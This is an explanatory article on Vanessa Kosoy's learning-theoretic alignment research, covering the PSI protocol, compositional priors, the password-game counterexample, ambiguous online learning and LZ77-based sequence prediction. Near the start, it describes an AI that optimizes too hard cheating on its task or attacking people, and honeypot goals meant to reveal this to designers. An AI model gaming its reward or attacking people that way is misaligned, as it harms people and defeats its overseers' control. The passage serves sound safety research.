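1. Develop the theory of agents until there are fairly good solutions to all five key problems, and to any others that appear along the way.
2. Turn PSI from an informal idea into a rigorous toy model, then into a semi-realistic one.
3. Answer the questions from outside computer science that the design or its guarantees depend on.
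4. Build the AI, with enough engineering and security work to make sure the assumptions of the guarantee hold.

Most of the second step has to wait for the first, although some can happen in parallel. The toy models would have to meet increasingly strict limits on computation, ending with a running time that grows only polynomially with the length of a hypothesis. Kosoy would call a model semi-realistic if people could conceivably build it in a utopian scenario, such as one where all other AI research stopped and they had 100 years.

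In 2023 PSI was still an informal model, and Kosoy has not published a toy model of the whole protocol since then. Nobody knows how much capability an AI would lose by following it. The unusual goal could make learning harder, even without any adjustments to the prior. Kosoy thought the loss might be small, or that somebody might prove a large loss unavoidable.

She has also described a more limited protocol, autocalibrating quantilized reinforcement learning. People would protect the world themselves, using tools that an AI designs, such as nanotechnology. The AI's reward covers only the design task, not constraints like "don't kill anyone". The protocol assumes that doing the task properly is easier than cheating or attacking people. The AI gradually increases how hard it optimizes until its performance is good enough. If the assumption holds, it reaches that point before an attack becomes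 worthwhile.

In case the assumption is false, the designers add honeypots, which are harmless goals that also earn the full reward. A honeypot is harder to reach than the proper solution but easier than an attack, so an AI that optimizes too hard should pursue the honeypot first, which would show the designers that it is optimizing too hard. This protocol doesn't require the AI to model people, but it applies only to tasks whose reward somebody can write down.

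In the later funding summary, Kosoy mentions PSI once, as "one candidate approach" to a protocol whose safety the theory might eventually prove.

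## Why did compositional learning theory become a main focus?

Kosoy's search for a frugal universal prior began with a few paragraphs in the 2018 essay and led to compositional learning theory, now one of her group's three focus areas. Such a prior would favour simple hypotheses and be able to describe a rich world, yet still let an agent learn and plan efficiently. A realistic measure of agency for physicalist superimitation (PSI) would ideally use one.

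### Hierarchies in the 2018 essay

Kosoy argued in 2018 that nearly everything in the world has layers, and she wanted regret bounds that make use of them. She described three types of hierarchy:

- In time, some processes run much faster than others. Someone planning next year's crops can treat the daily weather as an average, because it will go through all its usual states many times before the harvest.
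- In space, each region mainly affects its neighbours. Kosoy suggested modelling the world as a grid of cells and borrowing methods that physicists use to relate small scales to large ones.
- In information, an agent can first learn what general class of world it is in, then a narrower class, and finally the particular world. This is a form of learning how to learn.

Known regret bounds describe learning by trial and error. They guarantee good performance only after the world has had time to reset or settle down many times. If each cycle takes a year and the agent needs 1,000 of them, the guarantee is useless. Kosoy thought an agent with a good model should be able to predict what comes next without waiting for a full cycle, and she expected a superintelligent AI to succeed at a decisive task on its first attempt.

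She also hoped the hierarchies would narrow the gap between weakly feasible algorithms, which can handle only short hypotheses, and strongly feasible ones. Deep learning gave some support to this hope, since many of its successes came from convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns all over an image and so seem to exploit the spatial hierarchy.

### What a frugal universal prior has to do

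By 2023 Kosoy was looking for a language to describe a world made of parts. An example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows why she needed one. A world of 20 objects, each with 10 possible states, has 10²⁰ joint states. A planner that examined a billion of these every second would take about 3,000 years to examine them all. The regret bound for posterior sampling contains the square of the number of states, so it would guarantee nothing about learning until the agent had completed more than 10⁴⁰ episodes.

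If the objects don't affect each other, 20 tables with 10 rows each, or 200 rows in total, describe the same world. The agent needs a way to notice and use this. A short description isn't enough, however, because planning can be much harder than simulating. For example, a computer can easily simulate an MDP whose state is partly hidden, but finding even an approximately optimal policy for one is PSPACE-hard, which probably makes it harder than the NP-complete problems.

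Kosoy therefore set four requirements for the prior:

1. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight.
2. It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis.
4. If the world has no traps, a learning algorithm can run in polynomial time and satisfy a good regret bound.

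The priors that theorists already know each fail at least two of these.

| | Favours simplicity | Rich | Fast planning | Fast learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior | yes | yes | no | no |
| Programs with a time limit | yes | yes | no | no |
| Small MDPs | usually not | no | yes | yes |

The second row is a compromise that keeps the Solomonoff prior but limits how long its programs may run. This makes the agent computable, but usually still too slow to be practical. Kosoy suspects that the limit doesn't help because it has nothing to do with how a program is built from parts.

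The list is similar to the one in the 2018 essay, which already included Occam's razor, some form of universality and a regret bound with a feasible algorithm. The main addition is the explicit requirement about planning, although Kosoy thinks the fourth requirement probably implies it. She also wants versions of the prior for infra-Bayesian, metacognitive and physicalist agents, so even a complete solution for ordinary agents would be only a first step.

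### Three candidate languages

In 2023 Kosoy had three starting points for the language and thought the right answer might combine several of them.

Compositional polytope-MDPs build large worlds out of small ones with two operations. The first puts parts side by side. The parts don't interact, only one is active at a time, and the total reward is a weighted sum of their rewards. The second places a fast process inside a slow one.

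For example, a baker adjusts an oven every minute, while the business changes from month to month. From the monthly point of view, only averages matter, such as the number of loaves per day. Let p be an average that the monthly plan might demand, and let q be a way of running the oven. The planner first works out

r′(p) = max of r(q) over all q that deliver p

where r(q) is the reward from running the oven in that way. It then plans the months using r′ and never has to consider individual minutes. The baker wants 400 loaves a day only for the sake of the business, so this method also gives a formal account of instrumental goals, the things an agent wants as means to something else.

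The best policy takes only polynomial time to compute, which meets the third requirement. But the language is restricted. The function r′ has to be affine, so each extra loaf must change the best achievable reward by the same amount. Parts that sit side by side can't interact, whereas in a real room a cup falls if somebody tips the table it rests on. Kosoy wanted to add more operations, connect the states to what the agent sees, and prove regret bounds. Students in the MATS programme wrote a draft on the subject, which was still unpublished when she wrote her later review.

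**String machines** come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. Category theorists draw string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires stand for what passes between them. Kosoy's framework turns these diagrams into automata and machines that convert one string into another. The machines can involve chance, so they can also describe Markov decision processes (MDPs).

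One version of the framework can describe any Turing machine, which makes it as expressive and as impractical as AIXI's programs. Kosoy saw natural ways to restrict it but didn't know which problems each restricted version could express. Ali Cataltepe began to address this question in 2024 with filtered string machines, which account for running time within the formalism in a way Kosoy found rather elegant. Nobody had yet shown how an agent could plan with such machines or learn them efficiently.

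**Infra-Bayesian logic** combines logic with sets of probability distributions. In ordinary logic, a predicate such as "is heavy" corresponds to the set of heavy things, while in Kosoy's logic it corresponds to an infradistribution, the object an infra-Bayesian agent uses to represent its beliefs. A formula can describe which distributions over next states a world allows, leaving the rest open. But Kosoy couldn't fully define what the formulas mean because of technical difficulties. A simpler version is fully defined but seems less natural for describing an agent's environment. She saw hints that the simplest version might be easier to compute with than ordinary propositional logic, though this was unclear.

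None of the three met all four requirements. In her later review, Kosoy still considered the problem open, but she had realized that it might be closely related to categorical systems theory, a mathematical language for describing how systems fit together. Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu (2025) take a similar approach to reinforcement learning in *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. They treat MDPs as models of tasks and study what has to be true for the tasks to combine reliably. Their framework represents tasks, but Kosoy also needs learning guarantees.

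### What the password game rules out

A good language would still not give Kosoy the regret bound she first hoped for. She had expected a bound of roughly the form

regret ≤ C · Kᵃ · Dᵇ · Nᶜ, with c < 1

where K is the length of the world's description, D is its diameter (the longest travel time between two states), N is the number of steps, and C, a and b are constants. This seemed reasonable because Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had proved something similar for bandits, in which regret grows with the square root of the information the agent has to learn.

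The password game is a counterexample. With a 20-digit binary password, K is about 20 (ignoring a constant for the rules) and D is about 40, but finding the password takes an average of about half a million attempts, or some 10 million steps. An agent that knew the password would earn a point at almost every step during that search, so the regret is also about 10 million.

If all three exponents are ½, the formula gives about 130,000 times C over the 21 million steps it takes to try every password, so C must be at least 80. With a 40-digit password, C must be at least about 59,000. The required C keeps growing as passwords get longer, so no constant works. The same happens for any other exponents with c below 1, because the search time roughly doubles with each digit while K and D grow only in proportion to the number of digits.

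Kosoy's proposed repair is to separate random detail from the structure an agent could learn. Nobody can infer a random password from anything else, for example, so she argues that a theory shouldn't require an agent to learn it efficiently. Algorithmic information theory already has a way to make this separation, which is to describe an object in two parts, a program p and an input q, whose total length is within a small margin of the shortest possible description. The length of the shortest suitable p is the object's sophistication, which measures how much structure it has.

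If the rules of the password game take 300 bits and the password takes 20, then the program p can contain the rules and its input q can contain the password, so the sophistication is at most about 300 bits. The program must halt on every input, so p can't be a general interpreter with everything else put into q. A repaired bound would have to let regret grow exponentially with the 20 random bits, but regret might grow only polynomially with the 300 structured bits.

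The Bayesian version of this idea treats the password as a random outcome within the world, not as part of the hypothesis. The benchmark is then an agent that knows the rules but not the password, and so also has to guess.

Kosoy did not prove a bound of this type, and the choice of margin may require care. Sophistication also does not account for running time, so a password that a short but extremely slow program can generate counts as structure, even though no practical agent could work it out.

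### Learning the states themselves

The password game also affects a simpler problem. Learning theorists usually assume that the agent knows which states its world can be in. A real agent has to discover them, and the best bound Kosoy knew for this case grew with the number of ways to represent the world, which she expected to be astronomically large. As a first step, she proposed "unifilar MDPs". In these worlds, a finite-state machine tracks the state from the agent's actions and observations. The agent has to learn this machine, but once it has, it always knows the current state.

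Kosoy later found that others had already studied these worlds as regular decision processes. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes a 2022 paper by Ronca and De Giacomo on learning them efficiently. Even a small machine can contain a password game. For a password of 20 binary digits, about 40 states are enough to record how many digits the agent has typed, whether they are all right so far, and whether the agent has won. Ronca and De Giacomo avoid the difficulty by assuming that an agent acting at random is likely to reach every state. This assumption excludes the password game, because random typing finds the password about once in a million attempts. Kosoy called it "clearly insufficiently general" but an interesting place to start.

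### Learning which outcomes are possible

Kosoy then turned to online learning, a simpler setting with no actions to plan. The learner answers a series of questions and finds out the right answer after each one. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a version in which the laws of the world may allow several answers. For example, the laws of physics limit how fast a parked car can be moving a second later, but they don't determine whether it will stay where it is, because that depends on the driver.

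The learner therefore predicts a set of outcomes α. If x is the situation, y is what actually happens and h(x) is the set of outcomes the true hypothesis allows, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h(x)

The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if its answer leaves out the actual outcome and an underconfidence mistake if its answer includes an impossible one, so it can't avoid mistakes by always answering that anything might happen.

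Kosoy's interest in compositional learning theory came from the idea of building a model one part at a time. An agent that has learned only the first part has a partial model, and a theory has to define what a partial model is. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is one kind, but the agent judges it by its worst-case reward, so it is closely tied to the agent's goals. In a post introducing *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy wrote that building a model piece by piece shouldn't depend so strongly on the reward.

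Her main theorem assumes that the number of possible outcomes is finite and that the true hypothesis is in the learner's class. It uses two measures of how hard the class is to learn. The Littlestone dimension L is, in ordinary online learning, the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner. The ambiguous Littlestone dimension AL is Kosoy's counterpart for predictions that are sets. The version in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2026), states the result in terms of both:

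| L | AL | Mistakes the best learner may make in N rounds |
|---|---|---|
| finite | finite | never more than AL |
| finite | infinite | about √N, up to logarithmic factors |
| infinite | infinite | N, a mistake in every round |

The middle case doesn't exist in ordinary online learning, but it occurs in one of Kosoy's examples, which a row of numbered buttons can illustrate. One button always lights a lamp, but the learner doesn't know which one. Each of the others may or may not light it on any given press. Somebody else chooses which button to press, and the learner predicts the result.

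Over a million presses, the learner can answer "lit or unlit" for the first 1,000 presses of each button and then, if the lamp has come on every time, answer "lit" until it fails to come on. The special button causes at most 1,000 underconfidence mistakes. At most 1,000 other buttons can reach 1,000 presses, and each causes at most one overconfidence mistake. The total is at most 2,000 mistakes, and Kosoy's theorem shows that no learner can guarantee fewer than 1,000.

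This is difficult because the learner never finds out about its underconfidence mistakes. When the lamp comes on, that matches one of the two outcomes the learner predicted. Theorists already knew this difficulty from "apple tasting", where a learner finds out the right answer only after giving one of its two possible answers, just as you have to bite an apple to know whether it is good. Kosoy proved that every apple-tasting problem can be translated into an ambiguous learning problem with the same best achievable number of mistakes, which explains why both have the same three cases.

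Ambiguity can cause a learner to make many more mistakes. With a million hypotheses, an ordinary learner makes at most 20 mistakes, because it can discard at least half of the hypotheses each time it is wrong. In the ambiguous case with a million buttons, an opponent can force 999,999 mistakes over a trillion rounds. The theorem also doesn't cover learners with no correct hypothesis, and Kosoy's first attempts suggested that the usual methods don't work for them.

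Kosoy called the work her first rigorous foray into compositional learning, but its connection to compositionality is still loose. The theorem holds for any class of hypotheses, whether or not they are made of parts. She also reported results, not included in the paper, showing that AL behaves well when one splits a class of hypotheses in certain ways. The estimation method she and Appel developed for robust bandits also suggested an easier variant, in which the learner names one outcome instead of a set. Her attempts to get efficient compositional algorithms out of the framework "haven't produced much so far", and by June 2025 she was more optimistic about other approaches.

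### Predicting repetitive sequences

One of those approaches led to a series of papers in 2026 whose results meet more of the requirements for a frugal prior than any earlier results. A predictor reads a sequence one symbol at a time and guesses the next symbol. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) wants a predictor that runs efficiently, has a proven limit on its mistakes, and eventually predicts almost perfectly on many natural kinds of deterministic sequence. She knew of few methods that do all three. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, deep learning has no strong proven limits on its mistakes, and some efficient statistical methods can learn no deterministic sequences except periodic ones.

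Kosoy measures a sequence's complexity by the size m of its smallest straight-line program, a list of rules that each join shorter pieces into a longer one. Take the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 01101001. To produce it, start with 0 and keep appending a copy of everything so far with each bit flipped. If X is the sequence at one stage and Y is its flipped copy, the next stage needs only two rules:

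X′ = XY and Y′ = YX

After 20 stages, about 40 rules have produced 1,048,576 symbols. Kosoy's predictor makes at most about m · log₂ n mistakes, up to a constant, on a sequence of n symbols produced by m rules. Here the bound is about 800 mistakes in more than a million predictions. The predictor's memory has a similar limit.

The method comes from stringology, the study of algorithms on strings. It uses LZ77, a compression algorithm that replaces a repeated stretch with a pointer to an earlier copy. Kosoy knew of no earlier work that had used LZ77 for prediction, although others had used a related algorithm, LZ78. LZ78 can't compress a million symbols to much less than 1,000 units, whereas LZ77 can compress them to about 20.

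The same paper contains a simpler predictor that shows how an algorithm can exploit a hierarchy. It groups the symbols into pairs, the pairs into blocks of four, and so on, and keeps a dictionary of the distinct blocks at each level. After 0110100, the current pair starts with 0. The only pair it has seen that starts with 0 is 01, so it correctly predicts a 1. When several known blocks fit, it checks larger blocks and takes a vote. This predictor works well when a small automaton can compute each symbol from the digits of its position. But somebody has to choose in advance whether to write positions in base 2, base 3 or another base, and the wrong choice can ruin the result, a problem that straight-line programs avoid.

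The next two papers use richer measures of complexity. In *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), a description can also specify that evenly spaced symbols repeat earlier evenly spaced ones. The predictor still runs in polynomial time, and its number of mistakes is at most about the complexity times log n, but Kosoy had no useful limit on its memory. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) restricts the descriptions to get that limit. These descriptions build sequences by interleaving shorter ones, as when aaaa and bcbc become abacabac, and the number of sequences interleaved at once must come from a fixed list. Both mistakes and memory then grow almost in proportion to the complexity, though memory also grows exponentially with the length of the list. Kosoy doesn't know whether this trade-off between richness and efficiency is unavoidable.

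These predictors favour simplicity and learn quickly, but they don't choose actions, so they don't plan. The languages are also still far too limited for the real world. Noise is a particular problem. If random errors change 1% of a million symbols in the Thue–Morse sequence, the shortest straight-line program needs thousands of extra rules. The mistake bound rises above 100,000, although somebody who knew the underlying sequence would be wrong only about 10,000 times. When asked how the LZ77 predictor would do on ordinary text, Kosoy replied that she hadn't tried it and that the deterministic setting was "just a toy model".

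### Why Kosoy made it a priority

In June 2025 a reader asked Kosoy why anyone trying to solve alignment should be interested in ambiguous online learning. She answered that people can trust an AI to infer the right goal from its training only if they know how its learning algorithm generalizes. A formal definition of a person's values probably requires similar guarantees, because those values may be the goals that the person is provably good at pursuing. She conjectured that compositionality is the missing ingredient, since it is common enough to apply almost everywhere and may be strong enough to make learning efficient. She had already had some success with the same idea in control theory.

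In April 2026, in a post introducing *Stringological sequence prediction I*, she gave a more self-critical reason, the gap between theory and practical algorithms, which she considers the most serious criticism of her agenda. Until then, the agenda's models had been either far too simple, like small MDPs, or computationally infeasible, like AIXI. She called the new series the first major step toward closing the gap.

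She plans to extend the results to random processes, then to robust reinforcement learning, metacognitive agents and finally her physicalist framework. She thinks the group would then arguably have solved inner alignment and the problem of specifying an AI with limited computing power that reliably makes diamonds. These goals are far from the existing results on predicting deterministic sequences, and she has only "concrete leads" for the first extensions.

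### The changed stance on deep learning

In 2018, Kosoy described the success of deep learning as a key puzzle. She thought solving it would probably help alignment but might also make AI more capable. She left the problem to the many academics already working on it.

By 2023 the risk of advancing AI capabilities had become a separate main reason. Kosoy advised alignment researchers to take up the subject only if they were especially well placed and had the discipline to keep dangerous results private. She also thought it plausible that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, already learn with something like the frugal universal prior. If so, research on deep learning and research on compositional languages study the same thing in different ways.

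In the funding summary, by contrast, Kosoy hopes to explain deep learning or to compete with it. According to the more specific April 2026 post, her complexity measures might predict how well neural networks generalize, which researchers could test by experiment. More ambitiously, the theory could lead to a practical way of building AI without deep learning.

Part of this change is easy to explain, since Kosoy still doesn't study neural networks directly and already in 2018 expected hierarchies to account for some of their success. But the risk of advancing AI capabilities that she described in 2023 applies at least as much to a new algorithm that could compete with deep learning as to a theory of existing algorithms. She acknowledged then that the risk might apply to other parts of her agenda. She doesn't discuss it in the funding summary or in either post, so she has explained why she works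 on compositionality but not why she now gives the risk less weight.
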